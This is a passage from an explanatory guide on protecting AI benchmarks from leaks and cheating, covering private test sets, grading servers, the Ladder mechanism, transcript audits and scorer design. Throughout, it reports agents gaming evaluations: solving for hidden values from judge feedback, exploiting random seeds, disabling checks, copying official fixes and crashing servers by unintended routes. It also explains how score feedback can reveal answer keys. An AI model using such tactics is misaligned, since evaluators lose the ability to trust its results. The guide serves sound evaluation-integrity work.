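| Marker string (a unique piece of text in every benchmark file) | Accidental training, if developers filter out files that contain it | Training on copies without the string; web search |
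| Encrypted answer file | Readable answers in search results and training data | Decryption by an agent that finds the key and can run code |
| Site blocklist | Visits to pages known to contain answers | Visits to copies and new pages |
| Fresh questions | Recall of the exact question | Recall of a similar question; leaks after publication |
| Private test set | Searching for the answers or training on them | Misuse by anyone who holds the set |
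| Grading server | The need to give outsiders the answers | Gradual leaks through the scores |

Encryption protects a file only while its key stays secret, and a benchmark's creators may have to publish the key so that other researchers can use the benchmark. Marker strings work only if model developers cooperate. OpenAI, which calls marker strings "canary strings", recommends using both them and passwords.

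A solver may already know the answer to a newly written question. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent created benchmarks, including one in which solvers repair faulty code for training models. An AI reviewer objected that two of the tasks used textbook bugs that the solvers had probably memorised. Both solvers scored at least 0.875 out of 1.

The physics benchmark CritPt combines several of these protections. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 physicists write unpublished problems whose answers are hard to guess and don't appear in search results. They published the solution to only one of the 71 problems. Other researchers can get a score by sending their solvers' answers to a grading server.

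Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)* gives the server's rules for the revised version, CritPt v2. Only approved labs and researchers may use the server, and by default they can make up to ten requests in 24 hours. Each request must include an answer to every problem. The server returns the average accuracy and counts of timeouts and errors, but no results for individual problems.

The server can't verify how a solver reached its answers. In each request, the person submitting the answers reports the model and its settings, such as whether it had web search. Keeping the reference answers private also makes them harder to check, as the reviewers in the physics audit found.

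### Who holds the answers

Keeping a test set private does not prevent leaks by the people who hold it. A developer that pays for a benchmark or runs the evaluation itself may have access to the questions and answers, which can then enter its training data by mistake.

The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 revises an earlier account of training on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with public training and test sets. Anthropic had first stated that it trained only on the public training set, and had charted scores on the public test set. It had actually mixed the two sets and divided them again for training, so the model may have trained on some of the puzzles used for the charted scores. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores that the ARC Foundation had reported on a semi-private set, which Anthropic says it did not train on.

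The new scores were still useful because an outside organisation had kept a separate set of puzzles. But an outside evaluator doesn't have full control when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because it has to send the questions there. The evaluator can keep the answers to itself as long as the judge doesn't also run on that developer's servers. If the developer is also paying for the benchmark, the evaluator can withhold part of the test set from the developer and report who has seen the rest.

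### How scores reveal answers

If a scorer reports a mark for each answer on a yes-or-no test, one submission reveals the whole answer key, because the opposite of every wrong answer must be right.

An exact total also reveals the key, but more slowly. The solver submits a set of answers, then changes one answer at a time and sees whether the total rises or falls. With four questions whose correct answers are yes, no, no and yes, the submissions would be:

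| Submission | Total correct | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | Starting total |
| **no**, yes, yes, yes | 1 | Question 1 is yes |
| yes, **no**, yes, yes | 3 | Question 2 is no |
| yes, yes, **no**, yes | 3 | Question 3 is no |
| yes, yes, yes, **no** | 1 | Question 4 is yes |

This method reveals all *n* answers after *n* + 1 submissions, or 101 for a test of 100 questions. Better strategies need fewer, but none can guarantee finding every answer with fewer than 16. Each total has only 101 possible values, so 15 totals can't distinguish between all 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys.

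CritPt's answers are much harder to extract. Someone could replace the solver's answers with nonsense one at a time, but a drop in the average score would show only that the replaced answer was right. Testing all 70 problems this way would take 71 requests, or eight days at the default limit, and would not reveal the correct answer to any problem the solver had got wrong.

A participant can also inflate a score without working out any individual answer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which the participant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list tends to match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After *k* submissions, the score can exceed the true accuracy by an amount proportional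 to √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a leaderboard that used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers. The final list scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. It uses error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size η. If *E*ₜ is the error rate of submission *t* on the hidden data and *R*ₜ is the rate the Ladder reports, then:

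*R*ₜ = *E*ₜ rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if *E*ₜ < *R*ₜ₋₁ − η

*R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the step is 2 percentage points and the reported error rate is 30%. If the next submission has an error rate of 29.1%, the Ladder reports 30% again, because the improvement is less than 2 points. If its error rate is 27.3%, the improvement is large enough and the Ladder reports 28%. Changing one answer in a test of 100 questions moves the error rate by only 1 point, so most of the changes in the one-at-a-time attack would reveal nothing.

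The theorem behind the Ladder makes three assumptions:

- The *n* test items are independent random draws from one distribution.
- The loss on each item, meaning its contribution to the error, is between 0 and 1.
- The participant may base each submission on all earlier submissions and reports, but learns about the hidden answers only from those reports.

Let *B*ₜ be the lowest true error rate among the first *t* submissions, where the true rate is the average over the whole distribution. For any ε > 0:

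P(|*B*ₜ − *R*ₜ| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) log(4*t*/η) + 1)

With a suitable step size, the reported rate after *k* submissions is very likely to be within a constant multiple of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true best. The possible error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root of that number.

The proof relies on the report changing rarely. Each change lowers the reported rate by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η changes. This limits how many sequences of reports a participant could receive, and therefore how many different submissions they could make in response. A standard statistical bound then covers all these possible submissions at once.

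The guarantee is weak for small benchmarks. With 100 questions and ten submissions, the smallest error bound the formula can give at 95% confidence is about 65 percentage points, whatever the step size. Lowering that bound to 10 points would take about 26,000 questions.

These are worst-case figures. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on 4,000 answers, where a version that sets its own step size showed only a small bias. That version ranked 1,785 submissions from a real competition nearly the same way as Kaggle's system did. The competition had little score inflation, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants but doesn't test whether it stops dishonest ones.

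Keeping one Ladder for each participant also relies on nobody having several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share notes between parallel runs, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, are in effect one participant with many accounts.

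### Agents that can try again

UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that Inspect gives an agent one attempt at a task by default. If the evaluator allows more, the task's main scorer grades each submission, and the agent can continue after a wrong one. UK AISI points out that this often resembles real work, since an engineer may try several fixes for a bug and run the tests after each.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, three attempts raise a guesser's chance of passing from 25% to 75%. The Ladder would not prevent this, because its guarantee applies to an average over many items. On a single question, a correct answer raises the score from 0 to 1, which is more than any useful step size.

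The evaluator can also customise the message that follows a wrong answer, and a helpful message can give away much more. Suppose a solver has to find 17% of 240, which is 40.8, and the scorer replies "too high" or "too low". A solver that starts at 120 and keeps halving the remaining range will reach 40.78 on its ninth attempt. This is close enough to pass, so the solver can succeed without calculating a percentage.

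An agent used detailed feedback in a similar way during the development of ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. Agents work in one container and submit to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests and returns feedback. In one task, which was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, the judge returned the size of the error for each hidden case. The agent treated these errors as equations and solved for the hidden values over more than 400 submissions. It submitted a table of the answers and scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

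Agents also exploited chance. In a walking task, the judge always used the same simulated course, and one agent scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 other courses. In the game NetHack, an agent made its results more variable and submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

ByteDance revised or excluded the affected tasks, so these scores are not among *EdgeBench*'s official results. It made feedback less detailed where the details could reveal hidden values, limited the number of submissions and required a wait between them. For tasks that involve chance, the judge now uses several hidden random seeds. ByteDance acknowledges that these measures will not stop every attack of this kind.

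*EdgeBench* measures how well agents learn from experience, so removing the feedback altogether would defeat its purpose. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an average score of 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. The best of six two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. The continuous run kept its files and the results of its own tests as well as the judge's feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback alone contributed. Some of the gain could also have come from the agent fitting its work to the judge's hidden cases.

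The same doubt applies to a task in which a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its model of the wave's source was the weakest. It concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour. A scientist would also use such feedback to find a mistake, but the score can't show whether the improved method would work on another signal.

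An evaluator can give feedback from one hidden test set and calculate the final score from a second set on which the solver has received no feedback. Kaggle does this by ranking participants on a separate part of the test data after a competition ends. *EdgeBench* scores some snapshots of an agent's work without showing the agent the results, but it uses the same judge that gives the agent feedback. An agent that had fitted its work to the judge's cases would therefore still score well.

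Li and colleagues used a separate check of this kind for their benchmark-writing agent, which received two solvers' scores and tried to make its tasks harder for them. They tested a third solver and never gave the agent its results. On the final version of one benchmark, the first two solvers scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and the third scored 39.1. The tasks were therefore hard for more than the two solvers the agent had targeted.

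A question with a single fixed answer can't be divided into two sets. An evaluator who allows several attempts at it should at least report how many solvers passed on the first attempt.

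## How can an evaluator check that the separation held?

One misplaced file can expose the answer to the solver, even in a careful pipeline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, discovered that agents had found the flag for one of its Cybench challenges in a configuration file they could open, where someone had included it by accident. An evaluator can look for such faults before a run by testing the pipeline, and afterward by examining what the solver did.

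### Searching for leaks before a run

The evaluator knows the hidden data, so they can search for it in everything the solver can see, including files, prompts and tool outputs. A search for the flag would have caught CAISI's leak. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written guides help agents, searches the guides for expected outputs, file paths and task-specific constants before accepting a task.

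*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) has agents interview a simulated customer and then build another agent to do a job, such as checking invoices. Before any scored run, a program scans a trial run's files, model calls and event log for text that might indicate a leak. The researchers set it to flag too much rather than too little. It produced 348 warnings across seven tasks, and a person who read them in context found no real leaks. One of the flagged phrases was "ground truth", which agents use for test cases they make up themselves.

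False alarms are acceptable if someone has time to read them. But the scan had no real leaks to find, so its result doesn't show that it would have caught one. An evaluator could test this by planting a fake answer and checking whether the scan finds it. A text search can miss an answer in a compressed file or an image, and some leaks don't contain an answer. For example, Srivastava and colleagues kept one log away from the agent because its filename alone would have revealed that the customer was a simulation.

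Trial runs can expose leaks that nobody thought to look for. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several frontier agents on each new task and reviews their transcripts. If an agent finds a shortcut, such as an evaluation script left in its container, the task goes back for redesign.

### Submitting answers with a known verdict

The evaluator can also test the scorer with submissions whose correct verdict is already known:

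| Submission | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | The scorer rewards doing no work |
| The reference solution | Pass | The task, the reference or the scorer is broken |
| A different correct solution | Pass | The scorer insists on one approach |
| A plausible wrong answer | Fail | The tests are too weak |

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In one task, the agent should look up a ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse a refund. The scorer checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never looks up the ticket also passes.

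*Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, passed both basic tests. The reference solution earned full marks on all 300 tasks, and an empty run earned none. A passing reference solution shows that the scorer accepts at least one answer, but the solution and the scorer could share a mistake. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) therefore treats this result as evidence of internal consistency only, and checks recorded outcomes with a second scoring program. Its reference solutions use only the tools available to the agent, because a solution with extra access could pass a task that no agent could complete.

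A scorer that accepts the reference may still reject other good solutions. *EngiWorld* (2026), which covers engineering software, also tested its scorers on 85 alternative solutions, and the scorers accepted all of them. Its task authors label the alternative and faulty submissions before the scorer runs, and a second person reviews the labels without relying on the scorer's output.

Wrong answers test a scorer best when they are nearly right. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took correct fixes from SWE-bench Verified and removed from each one of the lines it added. For Terminal-Bench, they stopped the reference script early or corrupted one output file. They also describe a way to evaluate the test submissions, by deleting one check from the scorer and seeing whether any verdict changes. If no verdict changes, none of the submissions depended on that check.

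Passing these tests shows only that the scorer handles the submissions someone thought to try. SplitBench rejected every prepared attack, but a later attacker still passed some of its tasks without solving them.

### CAISI's review of past runs

In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works. CAISI's *Background* explains that cheating is judged by the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking a written rule or realising that it has done anything wrong.

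CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model finds information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. NIST published these rates:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
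| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down.

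These rates are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. They also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

NIST warns that spot checks may miss cheating when it is rare. If 0.3% of runs involve successful cheating, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing none.

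### How accurate is an automated reader?

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared AI scanners with human reviewers. The scanners, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for four problems: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks a solver could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They graded each problem from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

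For access to the answers, the scanners read 1,081 transcripts and people checked 333 of them. The researchers adjusted the results to represent the full set:

| Scanner | Real cases flagged | Clean transcripts left alone | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Higher of the two grades | 75% | 80% | 37% |
| Average grade, rounded down | 39% | 96% | 64% |

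The scanners found real faults. One CORE-Bench task asked the agent to run a research project's code and report the labels on the final graph. The agent could read the labels in the plotting script, so it never ran the full analysis. In a SWE-bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

In many false alarms, the scanners flagged a normal part of the benchmark. They flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because looking for restricted information is part of the task. GPT-5.4 also flagged the ordinary conversation format of a customer-service benchmark as a leak.

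False alarms become a bigger problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts involve access to the answers. At its measured rates, GPT-5.4 would flag 7 of those 10 and about 158 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

The human labels may also be wrong. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded these transcripts, which may have biased their grades towards it. On the other hand, the researchers did not try to maximize the scanners' performance, so a scanner designed for one benchmark could do better.

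An evaluator who finds nothing can still work out how much that result means. If a share *v* of transcripts has a fault, and a reviewer detects a share *s* of those faults, then for *n* independent transcripts:

P(no faults detected) = (1 − *vs*)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts contain a fault (*v* = 5%), a person who detects 80% of faults has less than a 5% chance of finding none in 75 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner, assumed to detect half the faults, needs about 120 transcripts to get the chance of finding none that low. At Sonnet's measured detection rate of 42%, it would need about 140.

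### HackDetect's three tests

An agent may open a hidden file and never use it, so a suspicious action alone doesn't show that a score is wrong. HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues used to identify the copied sorting network, applies three tests:

1. **Expose:** could the solver reach an answer, or some control over the scoring, that it should not have had?
2. **Exploit:** did the solver use it?
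3. **Mislead:** did the score reward that use, and so overstate the solver's ability?

A program first picks out possible evidence from the transcript. A judge, GPT-5.5 by default, examines each item and can open the run's saved files, but it can't run code or change the score. Another check rejects any finding that cites a nonexistent record.

HackDetect measures score inflation as:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

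*G* is the score with the shortcut, *S*(exploit), minus the score on the same task without it, *S*(intended). In the *EdgeBench* fluid-flow task, where an agent reconstructed the hidden values, *G* is 1.000 − 0.165, or 0.835.

The second score should ideally come from a rerun with the shortcut removed. Without a sound comparison, HackDetect reports the shortcut but doesn't estimate *G*. Shao and colleagues calculated *G* for five cases, with values from 0.447 to 1.00. The lowest came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this estimate is weaker than one from a rerun. The highest came from a summarisation task in which the agent submitted nothing and received full marks. The agent exploited nothing, but the score was still misleading,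 so HackDetect counts it as a benchmark failure.

### The audit of 2,385 transcripts

Shao and colleagues used HackDetect to audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks. It flagged problems in 331 of 494 Frontier Science transcripts (67.0%), mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. It also flagged 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%) in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering jobs. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and HackDetect flagged no problems in five of them.

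To check the method, people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science transcripts by hand. HackDetect found 29 of the 38 cases of copying, wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions, and did not flag the remaining 3 transcripts, which involved memorised answers. The true rate of copying may therefore be somewhat higher than the rate given in the audit.

One AutoLab task shows why the three tests need separate answers. The agent had to train the smallest possible neural network that could judge positions in the board game Connect-3 to a required accuracy. AutoLab kept its reference solution away from the agent, but the setup script put the test positions and their correct labels in the agent's container, as `X_test.npy` and `y_test.npy`.

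The scorer loaded the agent's `solve.py`, used it to predict the label for each test position and compared the predictions with `y_test.npy`. An agent could have written a `solve.py` that read the labels from that file and returned them. The agent could then have submitted a network with no parameters and still received perfect accuracy, along with the maximum reward for small size.

The task fails the first test because the labels were readable. The records don't show that the agent used them, so HackDetect doesn't classify the score as misleading, and there is no inflation to calculate. The task still needs repair because another agent might open the file. Shao and colleagues recommend creating the test data only in the scorer's isolated environment. A search for leaks has to cover the test labels as well as the reference solution, because an agent can pass with either one.

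### Why reported cheating rates differ

CAISI's rate for Cybench is 0.3% and Dreadnode's is 33.0%. Both can be right, because they measure different things:

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, CAISI on Cybench | Successful cheating that a person confirmed | All runs |
| 33.0%, Dreadnode on Cybench | Cheating, successful or not | All runs under the baseline instructions |
| 67.0%, Shao and colleagues on Frontier Science | Passes that relied on a shortcut | Runs that passed |
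| 66.7%, Shao and colleagues on AutoLab | Tasks with an available shortcut, used or not | All tasks |

The AutoLab figure is not a rate of cheating, because in one of the 24 tasks the agent could have returned a stored answer but wrote a genuine program instead.

The choice of denominator alone can double a rate. The 494 Frontier Science transcripts were the passes from 960 runs, so the 331 problem cases are 67% of the passes but 34% of all runs.

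Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. CAISI's 0.2% rate for disabling checks and writing code for particular tests comes from five runs, all by o4-mini. Each of the five models attempted 498 tasks, so o4-mini's rate was 1.0% and the other models' rate was zero.

The measured rate also depends on which transcripts the researchers examine. On five of the benchmarks in the HackDetect audit, they examined only transcripts that already looked suspicious. SWE-bench Verified is one of the five, so its 21.7% rate is a poor estimate of how common the problem is across the benchmark. Researchers who publish a rate should therefore also report the models, the tasks, the definition they used, how they chose the transcripts and the number of failed attempts.

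### What a transcript cannot show

The solver writes part of its own transcript. Zhang and colleagues call the record of messages and actions the evidence an agent can most easily fake. In one of their tests, a scorer accepted a run because the conversation mentioned a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. A scorer that prioritized the database rejected the same run.

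The log of the agent's commands can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a script, the log may show the script's name but not the files it opened. HackDetect lowers its confidence when the submitted code is missing or the log cuts off a tool's output.

A reviewer may miss a problem even with a complete log. In a test that Shao and colleagues constructed, the scorer warmed up a program and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is normal programming practice, so a reviewer would have to know how the timing worked to see the problem.

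Memorised answers can leave even less evidence. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without searching for it. Both scanners and the human reviewer noticed this, but none was sure whether it was a fault in the benchmark or fair use of public knowledge.

An agent's transcript can't show a fault in the scoring code that appears only after the agent has finished. Evaluators should therefore keep the submission, the final state of the environment and the scorer's output along with the transcript.

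### Should an audit change the score?

Automated flags are too unreliable to justify changing a score on their own. At the error rates that Mohl and colleagues measured, an evaluator who gave zero to every run that GPT-5.4 flagged for access to the answers would wrongly penalize 16% of clean runs. The penalties would also be uneven, because the scanners make errors much more often on some benchmarks than on others.

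A person should review any flagged run. According to Mohl and colleagues, PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce AI research, searches its logs for forbidden web addresses and marks matching runs for review and possible disqualification. The reviewer can then apply HackDetect's three tests. If the solver used a shortcut and received credit for it, the evaluator can withdraw the pass and rerun the task with the shortcut blocked.

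A program can safely withhold a score when it can confirm a problem on its own, as SplitBench does after an infrastructure failure. Houlamy and colleagues specify that an attempt with such a failure never counts as a pass.

The review should include failed runs as well as passes, because checking only for undeserved passes would miss errors that wrongly lower scores. In one AutoLab task, inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

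## When is a simpler design good enough?

An extra stage in a pipeline can remove one kind of error from the scores and add another. The table compares six designs, starting with the simplest.

| Design | Error it removes | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole reply | Verdicts that vary from run to run | Rejects correct answers with extra words or a different format |
| One judge call | Rejection of correct answers in unexpected wording | Accepts plausible wrong answers; verdicts change with the prompt and the model |
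| Extraction, then comparison | Rejection because of the text around an answer | Extracts the wrong text, or none |
| Program first, judge as fallback | Most of the program's wrong rejections | The judge's wrong acceptances, on top of the program's |
| Several judges | Chance mistakes by a single judge | False confidence when the judges share a bias |
| Fully isolated pipeline | Leaked answers and tampered results | Lost submissions and mistakes in converting tasks |

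Only the fully isolated pipeline protects the hidden data and the grading from an agent. The other designs differ in how well they recognise a correct answer, so an evaluator may need to combine one of them with isolation.

### Weighing a leak against lost submissions

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the solver really solves. If the scorer rejects a share *a* of correct answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, then:

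score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose the true success rate is 40%, and the scorer rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The score is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39.0%. This is close to the truth partly because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. An evaluator who has measured *a* and *b* on a hand-marked sample can also correct for them:

*p* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 40%

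Now suppose a leak lets a share ℓ of the unsolved tasks pass, while the scorer treats the rest as before:

score with leak = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)[ℓ + (1 − ℓ)*b*]

If ℓ is 20%, the score is 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.24 = 50.4%. An extra stage might remove the leak but lose a share *d* of all submissions, which then count as failures:

score with extra stage = (1 − *d*)[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

If *d* is 3%, the score is 0.97 × 0.39 = 37.8%. The leak added 11.4 points and the extra stage costs 1.2, so the stage is clearly worth having. It would cost more than it saves if:

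(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)ℓ < *d*[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

With these figures, the leak adds as many points as the extra stage loses when it lets about 2.1% of unsolved tasks pass. A 1% leak would add only 0.6 points, and the stage that removes it would lose twice as many. If the solver only returns text and can't reach the stored answers, the extra stage can only lose submissions.

The extra stage may still be worthwhile when the aim is to rank solvers. Suppose a second solver has a true success rate of 35% and exploits the 20% leak, while the first solver does not. Without the extra stage, the second scores 47.1% and the first 39.0%, which puts them in the wrong order. With it, they score 33.7% and 37.8%. This works only if the stage loses the same share of each solver's submissions. SplitBench, for example, mistakenly rejected submissions with symbolic links, which affected only GPT-6.1 Sol.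 An evaluator should therefore count losses separately for each solver and rerun any submissions lost because of the infrastructure.

### When extraction goes wrong

A scorer that extracts an answer and then compares it with the reference can fail at either step. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured both failures for 36 open-weight models on 15 sets of questions. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which a program extracted with a text pattern. They compared the resulting scores with the verdicts of a large judge model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of a sample.

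| Model and type of question | Points lost in extraction | Points lost in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Llama often didn't use the requested format. Gemma used it when answering from a passage, but its answers were often too wordy to match the short references. These errors also changed the rankings. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen 3 32B fell 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose six.

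A change in how often a program can extract a model's answers can look like a change in the model's ability. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested how models perform with compressed language, and some seemed to answer science and mathematics questions better when they wrote less. But the program could extract an answer from only 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary replies, compared with 87.9% of its compressed ones. *CAVEWOMAN* therefore doesn't report gains where the program extracted answers from fewer than 95% of the ordinary replies, which happened in 45 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

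Number formats cause similar problems. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available script that treats every full stop as a decimal point. In German, "2.000" usually means two thousand, but the script would read it as 2.

Careful design and checking can make extraction much more reliable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a program that looks first for a boxed answer and then tries other patterns. In a manual check of 500 replies, it extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Most of the failures came from replies that gave contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of words. The paper excludes failed extractions from its accuracy figures, which favours solvers that write unclear replies. Counting failed extractions as wrong, as Inspect does, is safer.

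A language model can also do the extraction. *LogicSkills* (2026) estimates that its extractor was faithful in 98–99% of 100 replies. In the one clear failure, the solver revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. The estimate depends on GPT-4o to flag suspicious cases, since a person read only 15 of the 100 replies.

### Comparing scorers on the same answers

*QAEval* (Yue, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs on 1,000 answers that people had scored. The paper's own system extracts the answer, applies a fixed rule, and sends anything the rule doesn't match to a small trained classifier.

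| Design | Agreement with human scores | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on the whole reply | 47.6% | 4 seconds |
| Extraction, then the same rule | 87.9% | Not reported |
| One GPT-4o judge call | 87.5% | 23 minutes |
| Extraction, then a GPT-4o judge | 90.6% | Not reported |
| Extraction, rule, then classifier | 92.3% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |

Extraction raised a simple rule's accuracy to about that of GPT-4o. The classifier may have had an advantage, because its training data came from the same collection as the test. The judges are also old models, so a current judge would probably do better.

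Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an even smaller checker, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled answers. On the MATH dataset it agreed with the reference verdicts 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% for a Qwen 3 judge almost 70 times its size and 73.3% for the text pattern. On DROP, a set of reading questions, it agreed 88.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the Qwen judge. The checker takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. A single large judge produced both the training labels and the reference verdicts, so the checker may partly have learned to copy that judge's tendencies.

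A fixed program may be enough to check numerical answers, but equivalent answers in different forms are still difficult. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) found that a specialised checker did about as well as GPT-5 on scientific answers, but that complex equivalences were hard for current models in general, and larger models were not much better. *VerifyBench* (2025) found that a general model, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted 92% of correct mathematics answers but was worse at rejecting wrong ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered most in training when answers were hard to verify.

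Written rules about which forms of an answer count as equivalent can improve a checker more than switching to a larger model. With such rules, checkers in *VerifiedLab* (2026) differed from the reference verdicts on only a few decisions per thousand, and the weakest model improved most. The rules didn't help checkers that already accepted too many wrong values, because a rule that permits more forms can't make a checker stricter. One proprietary model produced the reference verdicts, and although experts audited its work, some of the gain may come from matching its conventions.

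### A judge as fallback

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback like Inspect's for search questions. A judge checks only the extracted answers that don't exactly match the reference, so it can overturn a rejection but not a pass.

Suppose the program rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, while the judge makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are:

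correct answers rejected = 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

wrong answers accepted = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 6.0%

The combination rejects far fewer correct answers than either scorer alone, but it accepts slightly more wrong ones than the judge alone. The program should therefore be strict. QAEval's rule accepts any number within 5% of the reference, so it would accept 42.8 as the answer to "What is 17% of 240?" without sending it to the classifier. The rule decided 477 of the 1,000 test answers and was wrong on about 14 of them.

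### Repeated calls and panels

Averaging several scores from one judge reduces random variation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to give the best of four responses the highest score. Averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost, and three calls achieved about 70% of that gain. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised the accuracy of a single call by 3 points at almost no extra cost. With that sentence and eight calls, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% for 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 call.

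The test counted ties as mistakes, and averaging reduced GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. The gain could therefore be smaller for a verdict of right or wrong. Repeated calls also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A panel of different judges can correct such a mistake if most of its members avoid it. Suppose three judges each have the error rates from the first calculation, 10% and 5%, and decide by majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel rejects 2.8% of correct answers and accepts 0.7% of wrong ones. The solver with a true success rate of 40% then scores 39.3%. Adding judges doesn't compensate for a leak, however. With the 20% leak, the solver scores 51.2%, slightly further from the true rate than with one judge, because the panel rejects fewer correct answers and those rejections had partly offset the inflation.

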